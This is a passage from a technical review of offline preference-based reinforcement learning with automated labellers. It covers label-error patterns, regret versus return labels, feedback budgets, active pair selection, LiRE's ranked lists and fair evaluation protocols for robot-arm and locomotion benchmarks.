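The similarity column uses distances in the raw recordings. On HalfCheetah at 30 per cent, the agent earned less than half as much return with margin errors as with uniform errors, a difference of more than four standard errors. On Walker, margin errors were no worse than uniform ones.

Average returns differed most between error types on the robot-arm tasks. With 40 per cent of labels wrong on the button-pressing task, the average return was 1,238 for uniform errors, 2,907 for magnitude errors and 68 for margin errors. The error rate alone is evidently a poor guide to how hard a set of labels is to learn from.

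Across the three walking and running tasks, the eight patterns produced a lower average return than uniform flipping in 83 per cent of comparisons at a 10 per cent error rate. At error rates of 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the figures were 46, 75 and 67 per cent. These counts overstate the evidence somewhat. All eight patterns share one uniform baseline for each task and error rate, so five unusually good baseline runs would affect all eight comparisons. Many of the individual differences are also small compared with the spread between runs. Li, Kethireddy and Das chose the weights for the mixture of magnitude and margin separately for each task and error rate after trying several, which may exaggerate the mixture's effect.

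They also compared RIME with three methods that do not filter labels. RIME failed to come first in 94 per cent of cases on HalfCheetah, 63 per cent on Walker and 56 per cent on Quadruped, which they take as a sign that filtering fails to generalise. However, if all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75 per cent of the time. RIME did better than that on Walker and Quadruped, so only the HalfCheetah result clearly counts against it.

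The pattern of errors also cannot explain all of RIME's poor results. On Walker with 30 per cent uniform flips, the kind of noise RIME was built for, its average return was 363, while PEBBLE, which has no filter, averaged 535. The runs varied too much to show that PEBBLE is better, but RIME had no visible advantage even with this noise.

The results suggest that tuning a method on uniform noise alone is risky. Cheng and colleagues concentrated on uniform flips because B-Pref had found them especially harmful, and they expected a solution to a hard problem to adapt to easier ones. The later study found error patterns that were even harder, and the filter fails on them for a reason that more tuning on uniform flips would not reveal.

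Errors can do little harm when they fall on similar pairs. Li, Kethireddy and Das also had vision-language models, which take both images and text, compare pictures of a cart balancing a pole. The smallest model was wrong on 46 per cent of pairs, but most of its errors were on nearly identical images, and the agent reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for uniform flips at the same rate. A larger model was wrong on 7 per cent of pairs, but its agent did worse than one trained with uniform flips at that rate, with a return of −158 compared with −22. The larger model had only one run, so that comparison is weak.

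These errors may differ from the margin pattern in what "close" means. Two nearly identical images should get nearly identical rewards, but a reward model can also predict equal returns for two very different segments because it hasn't yet learned to tell them apart. A wrong label on such a pair removes the correction that would help the model most. The margin pattern is also extreme because it reverses every label below the threshold, whereas a person who can't see a difference would guess and be right half the time.

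Another drawback of the margin pattern for an offline dataset is that its errors depend on the learner, so two methods would receive different labels. It is better to base errors on the true difference in return. The random-choice judge already does this, since most of its errors fall on pairs with similar returns. A dataset builder could set β so that this judge is wrong on 10 per cent of pairs, then make a second set of labels with 10 per cent uniform flips and a third with the same share of errors on similar-looking segments. Storing the error-free label beside each noisy one lets others check the error rates.

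The printed formula for the magnitude pattern gives a flip probability above one half if the first segment has the larger torques and below one half if the second does, contrary to the paper's assumption that the order makes no difference. Ranking pairs by the absolute difference in the feature would remove this dependence on order.

### Judging by regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people do not judge by return. Their main example is a task in which an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. In one two-step segment the agent moves towards the goal, and in another it moves away. Both segments have a return of −2, so a judge that adds up rewards is indifferent, although every action in the first is optimal and every action in the second is a mistake.

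Knox and colleagues propose comparing segments by *regret*, the amount by which a segment's actions fall short of the best available ones. If the outcome of every action is certain, the regret of a segment A is

$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[R(A) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

where R(A) is the segment's return and V*(s) is the return that the best policy would earn from state s onwards. Suppose both segments begin five steps from the goal, so that V* is −5. The first ends three steps away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3), or 0. The second ends seven steps away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7), or 4. The judge prefers the segment with the lower regret.

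If outcomes are uncertain, regret is instead the sum over all steps of V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where Q* is the expected return from taking action a and following the best policy afterwards. The negative of each term is the action's *advantage*. This version leaves out luck, so buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision if the expected winnings are below the price, even if the ticket wins and the return is high.

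Regret also distinguishes segments that tie at zero under a sparse reward, and it doesn't favor a segment just because it starts in a good position. In the drawer example from the previous section, a judge that compares segments by regret therefore prefers the approaching arm to the idle one.

Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted the choices of human volunteers better than return did. They also prove that unlimited labels based on regret always identify the best policies, even if the judge makes no errors, whereas error-free labels based on return sometimes can't. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to win w points or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking only if w is above 10. An error-free judge of returns ranks winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing for every positive w, so its labels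 are the same whether w is 9 or 11. A judge of regret prefers the safe action when w is 9 and the gamble when w is 11.

The proof requires labels for every possible pair, which no real dataset has. Knox and colleagues therefore also ran a test with limited data on 100 small, randomly generated grid worlds. Learning from regret labels led to a near-optimal policy more often than learning from return labels at every dataset size, with and without random errors. However, each learner received labels that matched its assumption, so the test compares two combinations of judge and learner and does not show which learner would do better on the same labels.

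### Computing regret labels

Adding up stored rewards takes a line of code. Regret requires V* and Q*, and nobody knows these exactly for a simulated robot. For their Meta-World datasets, Hejna and colleagues estimated them in four steps:

1. They trained an expert agent with SAC until it succeeded 100 per cent of the time, using both the recorded episodes and new interaction with the simulator.
2. They used the expert's Q-function and policy to estimate the advantage of each recorded action.
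3. They added up the advantages over each 64-step segment, with later steps discounted.
4. They labelled the segment with the higher total as preferred.

Including the recorded episodes in the expert's training matters because the expert has to evaluate clumsy behaviour it would never produce itself. Without them, its estimates could be poor in the states that make up the dataset.

The main drawback is that each task needs a fully trained expert, in addition to the agents that supplied the recordings. Tasks that current algorithms can't solve therefore can't have regret labels of this kind, although they can have return labels if they have a reward function. The expert's errors also affect the labels. If its Q-function overrates some useless movement, the judge will consistently prefer segments that contain it, and users won't be able to detect the problem from the label file. Two teams that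 train separate experts may label the same pair differently, so dataset builders should publish the labels and the expert's networks as well as the code.

### How the criterion can favour a method

Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), the method that Hejna and colleagues introduced with these datasets, assumes that labels follow regret. It relies on a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a version of the problem that also rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied. In that setting, the advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives it:

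$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

CPL puts this into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward. Training then makes the actions in preferred segments more probable and those in rejected segments less probable, which produces a policy directly, without a reward model.

CPL works if the preferred segment contains the better actions, which return labels don't guarantee. In the drawer example, return labels favour the segment in which the arm idles beside the handle, so CPL would make idling there more probable, whereas a reward model could correctly learn that being near the handle has value. Return labels can therefore put CPL at a disadvantage regardless of how well it learns from the kind of labels it was designed for.

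The reverse problem is less severe in theory. Hejna and colleagues compared CPL with Preference IQL, which fits an ordinary reward model and then runs Implicit Q-Learning, and gave both methods the same regret labels. With these labels, the reward model learns an estimate of the advantage, which Implicit Q-Learning then uses as the reward. They prove that a reward equal to the true advantage has the same optimal policy as the original reward, and they argue that it should make the task easier for Preference IQL, because each step's reward already reflects its long-term consequences.

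The proof assumes a perfect estimate, which a reward model trained on a limited number of labels won't produce. With one comparison for every two segments, CPL beat Preference IQL on five of the six tasks when agents received the simulator's state, but the two performed about equally on most tasks when agents received images. CPL's lead in the state-based tasks may reflect a better method, labels that suit it, or both. Separating these explanations would require training both methods on both kinds of label. If CPL wins only on regret labels, its advantage depends on how the judge decides.

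Tests on human labels suggest that it matters whether the labels follow the criterion a method assumes. On the medium-replay data for Walker2d, CPL, which assumes regret, scored 48.3 and Preference IQL scored 71.6. Hejna and colleagues suspect that these labels don't follow regret closely, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance. On the Hopper replay data, CPL scored higher, 72.4 to 60.2, though Preference IQL's score there varied by about 20 points.

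### The case for summed reward

Labelling by return is convenient, and anyone with the same file can reproduce the labels exactly. Return is also used to score the trained policy, so a badly trained expert can't cause the labels to disagree with the score.

Regret labels also help the learner because they reflect the expert's knowledge of each action's long-term consequences. Hejna and colleagues point out that with the advantage as the reward, an agent needs to look only one step ahead to find the best action. With return labels, the learner must work out the long-term consequences itself, which makes them a harder test and perhaps a fairer one if the eventual annotators will not be experts.

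Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, and that this assumption holds less well for annotators with little expertise. Someone watching a robot hand turn a pen may see that the pen is turning without knowing whether a different grip would have turned it faster. Knox and colleagues also suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how researchers ask the question. If so, neither criterion is right for all human labels.

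Return and regret sometimes give exactly the same labels. If the environment is deterministic and both segments start in the same state and end in a terminal state, V* is the same at the start of both and zero at the end, so the segment with the higher return always has the lower regret. Dataset builders who can compare complete episodes from a shared starting state therefore get regret labels without training an expert, but each label then covers many more steps.

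## Choosing which pairs to label and how many

An automated judge can label every pair in a dataset at almost no cost. Researchers still limit the number of labels a method may use, called the *feedback budget*, because the judge stands in for people, whose time is expensive. The dataset's builder must choose the size of this budget and which pairs to label, and either choice can change which method looks best.

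### Feedback budgets

Published budgets differ enormously:

| Study | Task | Labels per run |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Small maze | 10 |
| Zhou and Biyik | Various D4RL tasks | 60 |
| Shin and colleagues | HalfCheetah | 200 |
| Choi and colleagues | Robot arm | 500 and 1,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | Mostly walking and mazes | 2,000 |
| Hejna and colleagues | Robot arm | 10,000 |

A result at one budget may not hold at another. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, tested two methods on five robot-arm tasks with 500 to 4,000 labels. One fits an ordinary reward model and then runs Implicit Q-Learning. The other, Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), fits the estimated values of actions directly to the labels and needs no separate reward model. A return-based judge labelled randomly drawn pairs. Each cell gives the success rate with the reward model, then with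 IPL, in per cent:

| Task | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 66.0 / 53.3 | 49.3 / 60.1 | 54.7 / 70.2 | 78.3 / 90.2 |
| Drawer Open | 65.9 / 62.1 | 87.2 / 78.7 | 89.7 / 89.5 | 94.6 / 96.6 |
| Sweep Into | 33.0 / 34.5 | 46.2 / 48.2 | 63.2 / 58.8 | 70.8 / 65.9 |
| Plate Slide | 54.6 / 52.9 | 57.2 / 55.8 | 23.9 / 55.4 | 55.2 / 54.9 |
| Assembly | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.7 / 1.5 | 0.0 / 1.7 | 2.6 / 5.5 |
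| Average | 44.0 / 40.7 | 48.1 / 48.9 | 46.3 / 55.1 | 60.3 / 62.6 |

The reward model is ahead of IPL by about 3 points on average with 500 labels, but IPL is ahead by about 9 with 2,000 labels. On Button Press, the order reverses between 500 and 1,000 labels. On Sweep Into, it reverses in the opposite direction between 1,000 and 2,000 labels, although the differences on that task are smaller than the spread between runs.

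More labels do not always help. The reward model's success rate on Plate Slide falls from 57.2 to 23.9 per cent when the budget doubles to 2,000 labels, then recovers. That one result accounts for about 70 per cent of IPL's average lead at 2,000 labels. Hejna and Sadigh point out that some random sets of pairs may be easier to learn from than others. They appear to have drawn only one set for each task and budget. If so, their five repetitions could not average out an unlucky draw. A builder can reduce this problem by drawing several sets for each budget and forming each larger set by adding pairs to a smaller one.

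In this experiment, labelling more pairs also gave the policy more behaviour to learn from, because it trained only on the labelled segments. In the usual setup, the behaviour dataset stays the same size and only the number of labels changes.

Differences between methods can also widen as the label budget grows. On Choi and colleagues' box-close replay data, doubling the budget to 1,000 labels added nearly 40 points to LiRE's success rate but only about 7 to an ordinary reward model's. Testing at several budgets is therefore safer, and because the labels are free, one budget can be far larger than any human study could collect. If a method still fails at that budget, a shortage of labels is probably not its main problem. On three of the robot-arm tasks, Choi and colleagues' ordinary reward model stayed below 50 per cent success even with 2,000 labels.

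### Random pairs and selection by disagreement

The simplest way to choose pairs is to draw segments at random, but when episodes differ in length, the mix of segments depends on how the script draws them. If it first picks a trajectory and then a starting point within it, a 60-step fall is as likely to supply a segment as a 1,000-step walk. If it picks a starting point from all the recorded steps, the long walk supplies far more segments. The documentation should state which method the builder used.

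Many random pairs teach the learner little, because its reward model already predicts the verdict correctly. *Active selection* tries to spend the budget on pairs whose verdict is still uncertain. Shin and colleagues measured this uncertainty with an ensemble of seven reward models, which started from different random weights and trained on the same labels. If a fraction p of the models predict that the first segment is better, the disagreement on that pair is

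$$p(1-p)$$

Disagreement is zero if all seven models agree, 6/49 (0.12) if they split six to one, and 12/49 (0.24) if they split four to three. In the mazes, the researchers first trained the ensemble on five random pairs. In each round they then searched many candidate pairs, had the judge label the one with the highest disagreement, and trained the models again with the new label included.

This formula counts how many models favour each segment and ignores how confident they are. The researchers therefore also tested *information gain*, which uses the probability p_i that each of the M models assigns to the first segment being preferred:

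$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i)$$

Here H is the entropy of a prediction, which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty, and p̄ is the models' average probability. If half of the models give a pair a probability of 0.55 and half give it 0.45, the disagreement is at its maximum of 0.25, but the information gain is only 0.007 bits because all the probabilities are close to 0.5. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the disagreement is the same but the information gain is 0.71 bits.

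The table shows the resulting policies' scores on the five datasets that passed Shin and colleagues' test with wrong rewards. A random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

| Dataset | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| maze2d-medium | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| halfcheetah-random | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
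| flow-merge-random | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| kitchen-complete | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

Disagreement outperformed random pairs on four of the five tasks. The exception was the traffic task, where the paper's table shows random pairs ahead, 110.1 to 89.0, and the section on that task also reports that random pairs did best. The paper's closing discussion contradicts both by stating that disagreement outperformed random pairs on all five tasks.

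Even those four wins are uncertain, because each figure is an average over only three runs. The appendix repeats most of the comparison with the interquartile mean, which gives two thirds of the weight to the middle run. By that measure, disagreement's lead shrinks from 14.8 points to 0.8 on maze2d-medium and from 15.3 to 6.7 on maze2d-umaze, but grows on the kitchen task.

The results also depend on the offline algorithm. The scores above come from Advantage-Weighted Regression. With Conservative Q-Learning, another common offline algorithm, choosing pairs by disagreement scored 54.8 on maze2d-umaze, while choosing them at random scored 87.0.

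A more accurate reward model did not guarantee a better policy. Shin and colleagues measured reward model accuracy in six environments. In all six, after ten rounds, models trained on pairs chosen by disagreement predicted held-out labels better than models trained on random pairs. In the traffic task, choosing pairs by disagreement raised accuracy from 84.1 to 88.1 per cent but produced a worse policy than random selection.

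Choosing pairs by disagreement may have the weakness of favouring near-ties. Choi and colleagues used disagreement to choose segments for LiRE's lists, which improved results on sweep-into and lever-pull but worsened them on button-press-topdown. They suggest that, on some tasks, it selects too many similar segments that are hard to tell apart. If the judge has a tie threshold, it will label many of those pairs as ties.

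Researchers still study active selection, and Zhou and Biyik used it in half of their 2026 runs. To support it, a builder has to publish more than a fixed file of labels, because a selection method needs many candidate pairs to choose from. In a small study with six people, Shin and colleagues had 100 labelled pairs from each person and selected 15 of them. Selecting by disagreement did slightly worse than selecting at random, with an average return of 117 against 120, and they attribute this to the small pool. An automated judge removes this limit if the builder supplies the labelling program and the hidden rewards, because researchers can then get a label for any pair, though each label has to count towards the budget.

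### Ranked lists

Comparing the same segment with several others also gets more from a labelling budget. If the judge prefers B to A and C to B, the learner can add "C is better than A" without asking. LiRE builds ranked lists this way, placing each new segment by *binary insertion*, the repeated halving of the list described in the previous section. If the judge declares a tie, the new segment joins the group of the one it tied with.

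Take five invented segments with returns of 60, 140, 95, 180 and 100, and a tie threshold of 12.5:

| New segment | Judge's answers | List afterwards, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| A (60) | None needed | A |
| B (140) | Better than A | A, B |
| C (95) | Better than A, worse than B | A, C, B |
| D (180) | Better than C, better than B | A, C, B, D |
| E (100) | Tied with C | A, {C, E}, B, D |

The judge's six answers put five segments in order, which implies a label for all ten possible pairs. Six separately drawn pairs would have given only six labels but would have covered twelve segments.

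This trade-off grows with list length, because sorting M segments takes on the order of M log M answers and produces M(M − 1)/2 pairs. Choi and colleagues used 100 answers per list, so a budget of 500 answers made five lists. Each answer yielded an average of 11.3 training pairs but only 0.47 distinct segments, compared with one pair and two segments when pairs are drawn separately.

SeqRank, an earlier method than LiRE, compares each new segment with a previously collected one and infers some further preferences from the resulting chain. Its lists had only 2.3 distinct ranks on average, against 9.3 for LiRE, and each answer produced about 2.2 pairs. With 500 labels, LiRE averaged a success rate of 74.8 per cent across the eight replay datasets, and SeqRank averaged 61.8 per cent. SeqRank did better on sweep, with 86 per cent against 78 per cent.

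LiRE's lead over an ordinary reward model has two causes. Besides using lists, LiRE replaces the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry formula with the predicted returns themselves, which it keeps positive:

$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \frac{\hat R(A)}{\hat R(A) + \hat R(B)}$$

Choi and colleagues tested the two changes separately. These are the average success rates over the same eight datasets, with 500 labels:

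| Formula and training | Separate pairs | Ranked lists |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 300 passes through the labels | 40.4% | 45.9% |
| Linear, 300 passes | 53.7% | 74.8% |
| Exponential, 5,000 passes | 56.7% | 74.6% |

With the usual formula, lists add only 5.5 points after short training and about 18 after longer training. They add 21 with the linear formula. Lists clearly help, but part of LiRE's gain over a briefly trained standard model comes from the formula, so comparing the two overstates the effect of lists.

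List length also seems to matter. With the linear formula and 500 labels on button-press-topdown, one long list reached 78 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for lists of 100 answers. Both results varied by about 18 points between runs, so the single list's advantage there is uncertain, though it also did best on lever-pull.

Several people cannot label one list at the same time, because each question depends on the previous answer. This hardly matters when a program does the labelling.

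### Why ties can break a list

A tie threshold breaks LiRE's assumption that ties are transitive. If P, Q and R have returns of 100, 110 and 120 and the threshold is 12.5, P ties with Q and Q ties with R, but R is strictly preferred to P.

No ranked list can reproduce all three comparison results. Putting all three segments in one group turns the strict preference into a tie, and putting R alone in a higher group turns its tie with Q into a strict preference. The resulting list depends on the order in which the segments arrive and on which member of a group represents it in a comparison.

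The list can even reverse the order of two returns. Suppose it starts with segments with returns of 100 and 113. A segment of 112 is compared with the 100 first, ties with it and joins its group. Segments of 5, 20, 50 and 150 then arrive and shift the middle of the list. A new segment of 101 is therefore compared with the 50 and then the 113, ties with the 113 and joins that group. The list now ranks the 101 above the 112, although the judge has made no mistake.

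These errors stay small if the program always uses the first member of a group for comparisons. Two segments in a group then differ by less than twice the threshold, and a reversal can only affect a pair that the judge would have called a tie. Setting the threshold to zero, so that only equal returns count as ties, eliminates the errors.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that transitivity may not hold in practice, but cite LiRE's good results with noisy labels as evidence that the method still works when it doesn't. Ties are common enough in their lists to be worth checking. A list built from 100 answers holds about 47 segments in nine groups, so roughly 9 per cent of the derived pairs are ties if the groups are equal in size, and more if they are unequal.

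### Dense and sparse comparisons

Hejna and colleagues tested Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) on two kinds of dataset that differ in how much they reuse segments. The *dense* datasets contain 2,500 segments and a label for every possible pair, which makes 2,500 × 2,499 / 2, or about 3.1 million labels. The *sparse* datasets contain 20,000 segments, each used in one pair, which makes 10,000 labels. Both kinds use labels based on regret instead of return.

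The dense datasets show less behaviour, but they would not be cheaper to label by hand. Ranking 2,500 segments by binary insertion takes about 25,000 answers, two and a half times as many as the sparse dataset needs. The following table puts the designs side by side:

| Design | Distinct segments | Answers from the judge | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| SeqRank | About 500 | 500 | About 1,100 |
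| LiRE | About 240 | 500 | About 5,700 |
| CPL, sparse | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| CPL, dense | 2,500 | About 25,000 if ranked by insertion | 3.1 million |

CPL gained most from dense labels. When agents received the simulator's state, it did better with dense labels than with sparse ones, despite training on an eighth as many segments. When agents received images, CPL with dense labels beat Preference IQL on four of the six tasks and tied on a fifth, a lead it mostly lacked with sparse labels.

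Those datasets differ in both the number of segments and the number of labels, so a further experiment kept 5,000 segments and varied only the number of comparisons per segment. CPL improved with more comparisons on every task except sliding a plate. Preference IQL changed less and sometimes got worse. Hejna and colleagues suggest that CPL benefits because it learns by contrasting good segments with bad ones, so more comparisons give it more informative contrasts.

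They attribute the decline of Preference IQL to a reward model that no longer fits its labels. On the door-opening task, its training loss was close to zero with two comparisons per segment and 0.16 with sixteen. However, they tuned the settings of both methods with 10,000 comparisons and left them unchanged for the larger sets, so a reward model with more training steps or a larger network might have continued to improve. Accuracy on new pairs would be a better test than training loss, because a flexible network can memorise a small set of labels and reach a loss near zero without learning a good reward.

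A comparison of methods that use dense and sparse labels should therefore report both the number of distinct segments and the number of answers from the judge. Counting only training pairs would make LiRE's budget look eleven times larger than it is. CPL's dense labels require more answers than the segment count alone would suggest.

### Overlapping segments and held-out pairs

Segments drawn at random from the same trajectory can share steps. If one covers steps 1 to 25 and the other steps 11 to 35, steps 11 to 25 add the same amount to both returns and cancel out, so the label depends only on steps 1 to 10 and 26 to 35. The shared steps also cancel in the predictions of a reward model that scores each step separately. The comparison is still valid, but it covers less behaviour than the segment lengths suggest, and the returns are more likely to be close enough for a tie.

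Two random segments from a large dataset rarely overlap, but when many pairs are labelled, each segment is likely to overlap with another. Each of Hejna and Sadigh's robot-arm datasets has 400 trajectories of 500 steps, or 200,000 steps. Their largest budget of 4,000 pairs requires 8,000 segments. At 25 steps each, those segments would contain as many steps as the whole dataset. Another random segment would overlap with about two of them on average, and only about one in seven such segments would overlap with none.

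Overlap between segments makes it hard to test a reward model on held-out pairs. If a builder labels 5,000 random pairs and sets aside the last 1,000 for testing, most of the test segments will contain steps from the training segments. A network that has memorised those steps can score well without learning anything general. Ranked lists make the problem worse. If the pairs "B over A" and "C over B" are in the training set and "C over A" is in the test set, the training labels already imply the test label.

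The remedy is to split the trajectories before cutting any segments, and to draw both segments of each test pair from the held-out trajectories. The held-out trajectories can stay in the unlabelled data used to train the policy, as long as no training label involves them. D4RL's maze data consist of one continuous trajectory, so a builder has to split them by time, leaving a gap between the two parts so that no segment crosses the boundary. If the source agents differ in skill, holding out all of one agent's trajectories gives a harder test, because the reward model hasn't been trained on labels for that agent's behaviour.

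Test pairs should be a random sample even if the training pairs are not. Pairs chosen by disagreement are unusually difficult for the models that chose them, so accuracy on those pairs would be a poor guide to accuracy on the rest of the dataset, and each method would be tested on different pairs. Using each test segment only once keeps the pairs closer to independent. If a model is right on 85 per cent of pairs, the standard error is about 3.6 points with 100 test pairs and 1.1 points with 1,000. An automated judge can label 10,000 pairs just as easily, which reduces the standard error to about 0.4 points.

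When test labels are generated automatically, an experiment can understate how many labels a method would need from people. Hejna and Sadigh found that a reward model produced worse policies if it trained for too few or too many steps, and they note that choosing the right number usually takes a validation set of preferences. In a real application, people would have to label that set too. A method that trains on 500 labels and uses another 500 to decide when to stop has a feedback budget of 1,000 labels. Labels used only to measure the finished model need not count, provided nobody uses the result to change its settings.

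## Comparing methods when the right answer is known

Automated labels let researchers score every trained policy with the reward function used to generate the labels. The comparison is useful only if researchers test the methods under the same conditions and don't use the hidden reward to favour any of them.

### The protocol

A fair comparison has these features:

- All methods learn from the same behaviour file and treat episode endings in the same way.
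- All methods get the same labelled pairs. A method that has to choose its own pairs gets the same judge and the same number of answers.
- Each method has several runs, which differ in the draw of pairs as well as in the networks' starting weights.
- Each policy-learning algorithm also has a run on the true reward, for reference, and a run on a wrong reward or shuffled labels, as a floor.
- The researchers fix the settings, and the rule for which policy to report, without looking at true scores.

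Reference runs with one popular algorithm are not enough. Kang and Oh trained an ordinary reward model on 1,000 labels and used it with two policy learners, Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) and their own method, APPO. On button-press-topdown-wall, where a wall stands between the robot arm and the button, the success rate was 0.5 per cent with IQL and 63 per cent with APPO. On sweep, it was 88 per cent with IQL and 17 per cent with APPO. From IQL's result on the wall task alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that the reward model had learned nothing.

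### What the usual measures miss

*Accuracy* is the share of held-out pairs on which the reward model predicts a higher return for the segment that the judge preferred. *Correlation* compares predicted returns y with true returns x, usually through Pearson's coefficient:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar x)^2 \sum (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

Both measures can be high even when the reward model is useless for the task. Suppose ten invented segments have true returns from 1 to 10. The arm presses a button in the best segment and hovers just above the button in the next two. Model A predicts returns correctly up to 8 but predicts 8 for all of the top three segments. Model B predicts e^x for a segment with a return of x.

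| | Accuracy on all 45 pairs | Correlation | Separates pressing from hovering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97% | 0.98 | No |
| Model B | 100% | 0.72 | Yes |

Model A's accuracy counts each of its three ties as half right. Model A has a far higher correlation, but it gives a policy trained on it no incentive to press the button.

Model B resembles what LiRE's linear formula produces. The usual formula and the linear one give the same probabilities if the linear model's return is the exponential of the usual model's return. Pearson's coefficient can therefore be higher for one formula than the other even when both models rank every segment identically. A rank correlation avoids this because it uses only the order of the returns.

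Choi and colleagues plotted predicted against true returns on box-close and found a closer match when the model was trained on ranked lists (LiRE) than on separate pairs. However, they used the segments the models had trained on, and LiRE had fewer of them, so the plots are weak evidence of how either model would score new behaviour.

*Normalised return* puts a policy's return J on a scale between two references:

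$$100 \times \frac{J - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{random}}}$$

D4RL uses an expert's return in place of J_true, so its scores are not percentages of what an offline algorithm could reach with the true reward. Some papers leave out the random policy and divide by the true-reward result. Choi and colleagues' baseline is a reward model with the linear formula and separate pairs. On a walking task with 500 labels, it earned 677, which is 81 per cent of the 840 that IQL earned with true rewards. But the best wrong reward gave 234, so the labels made up 73 per cent of the difference between 234 and 840.

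A poor reference also inflates the score. In the hardest room of the maze used by Yang and colleagues, no method using true rewards had an average return above 236, while good policies for another room exceeded 900. A preference method with a return of 200 in the hardest room would score 85 per cent but still fail nearly all of the time.

*Success rate* is the share of test episodes in which the robot completes the task. It does not measure how close a failed attempt came or how quickly the robot finished. An average of 50 per cent can mean that every policy works half the time, or that half of the policies always work and the others never do. With the linear formula, one method in Choi and colleagues' study averaged 47 per cent on box-close with a standard deviation of 40 points. The largest standard deviation possible at that average is about 50, so some of its runs must have succeeded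 most of the time and others hardly at all.

### LiRE and six other methods

Choi and colleagues' main experiment comes closer to the protocol than most. All methods used the same replay data, an automated judge and six seeds, and the experiment included IQL runs on the true reward and on wrong rewards. The table gives success rates in per cent with 1,000 labels. "Plain" is an ordinary reward model trained on random pairs. PT is Preference Transformer, which replaces the step-by-step reward network with one that also reads earlier steps. OPRL is Shin and colleagues' method of choosing pairs by disagreement. DPPO is Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization, and IPL is Inverse Preference Learning.

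| Task | Best wrong | Plain | PT | OPRL | DPPO | IPL | SeqRank | LiRE | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| button-press-topdown | 13 | 9 | 18 | 11 | 3 | 37 | 14 | 83 | 88 |
| box-close | 1 | 17 | 2 | 15 | 9 | 7 | 47 | 89 | 93 |
| dial-turn | 16 | 59 | 69 | 51 | 36 | 44 | 71 | 77 | 75 |
| sweep | 0 | 91 | 29 | 86 | 9 | 38 | 75 | 76 | 98 |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 2 | 81 | 56 |
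| sweep-into | 25 | 26 | 20 | 28 | 23 | 30 | 29 | 58 | 79 |
| drawer-open | 26 | 96 | 95 | 99 | 36 | 29 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| lever-pull | 1 | 51 | 73 | 53 | 9 | 40 | 95 | 99 | 98 |
| Average | 10 | 44 | 39 | 43 | 16 | 30 | 54 | 83 | 86 |

On box-close, LiRE scores 72 points higher than the plain model, a difference of about 15 standard errors if the published spreads are standard deviations over the six runs. It scores 4 points below the true reward, or 1.5 standard errors, so the two are hard to tell apart. LiRE comes first on every task except sweep. With 200 labels, it beats the plain model with 1,000 labels on seven of the eight tasks.

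On button-press-topdown, the plain model's 9 per cent is no better than the zero-reward floor. DPPO averages 16 per cent against a floor of 10, but that floor comes from IQL, and DPPO learns its policy differently. Running DPPO on shuffled labels would show whether it had learned anything on average.

Preference Transformer does worse than the plain model on box-close and sweep, possibly because of how it was applied. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, examined its rewards for a 712-step Hopper episode. The model had trained on 200-step segments, and when it labelled a longer recording in blocks of that length, the predicted reward rose and fell every 200 steps. Choi and colleagues' segments had only 25 steps, so a similar mismatch could have arisen, though they did not test for it.

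The experiment departs from the protocol because LiRE, SeqRank and OPRL selected their own pairs while the other methods used random ones, and because only LiRE used the linear formula.

### How a learned reward can beat the true one

On button-press-topdown-wall, LiRE succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for IQL with the true reward. The difference is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It also can't be due to LiRE's learned reward being more accurate, because IQL was given the true reward.

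The linear formula is one possible cause. If a model with the usual formula predicts returns of 0, 1, 3 and 4 for four segments, the equivalent linear model predicts 1, 2.7, 20 and 55. The gap between the two best segments grows from 25 to 64 per cent of the range. IQL copies recorded actions with a weight that grows exponentially with their estimated advantage, so a reward with larger gaps at the top makes it more selective among good actions.

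The results on this task fit that explanation. With 500 labels, LiRE reached 79 per cent with the linear formula and 1 per cent with the exponential one. Even after much longer training, the exponential version reached only 37 per cent. But the linear formula reached just 8 per cent with separate pairs, so the lists were necessary too.

The mismatch between return and success could also contribute. An arm that hovers by the button may collect a lot of reward without ever pressing it, and a policy trained on the true reward is optimized only for that reward. LiRE's policies could then succeed more often while earning a lower return. Choi and colleagues report only success rates for this task, and publishing the returns as well would show whether this happened. A learned reward may also give credit earlier than the true one, as Christiano and colleagues suggested.

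The true-reward run is therefore a reference for one algorithm at one group of settings, and a better-tuned run might beat LiRE. Tu and colleagues found that normalising rewards improved their results when the rewards were learned but lowered them substantially when the rewards were true. A true-reward run that copies the preference method's settings may therefore be too weak a reference.

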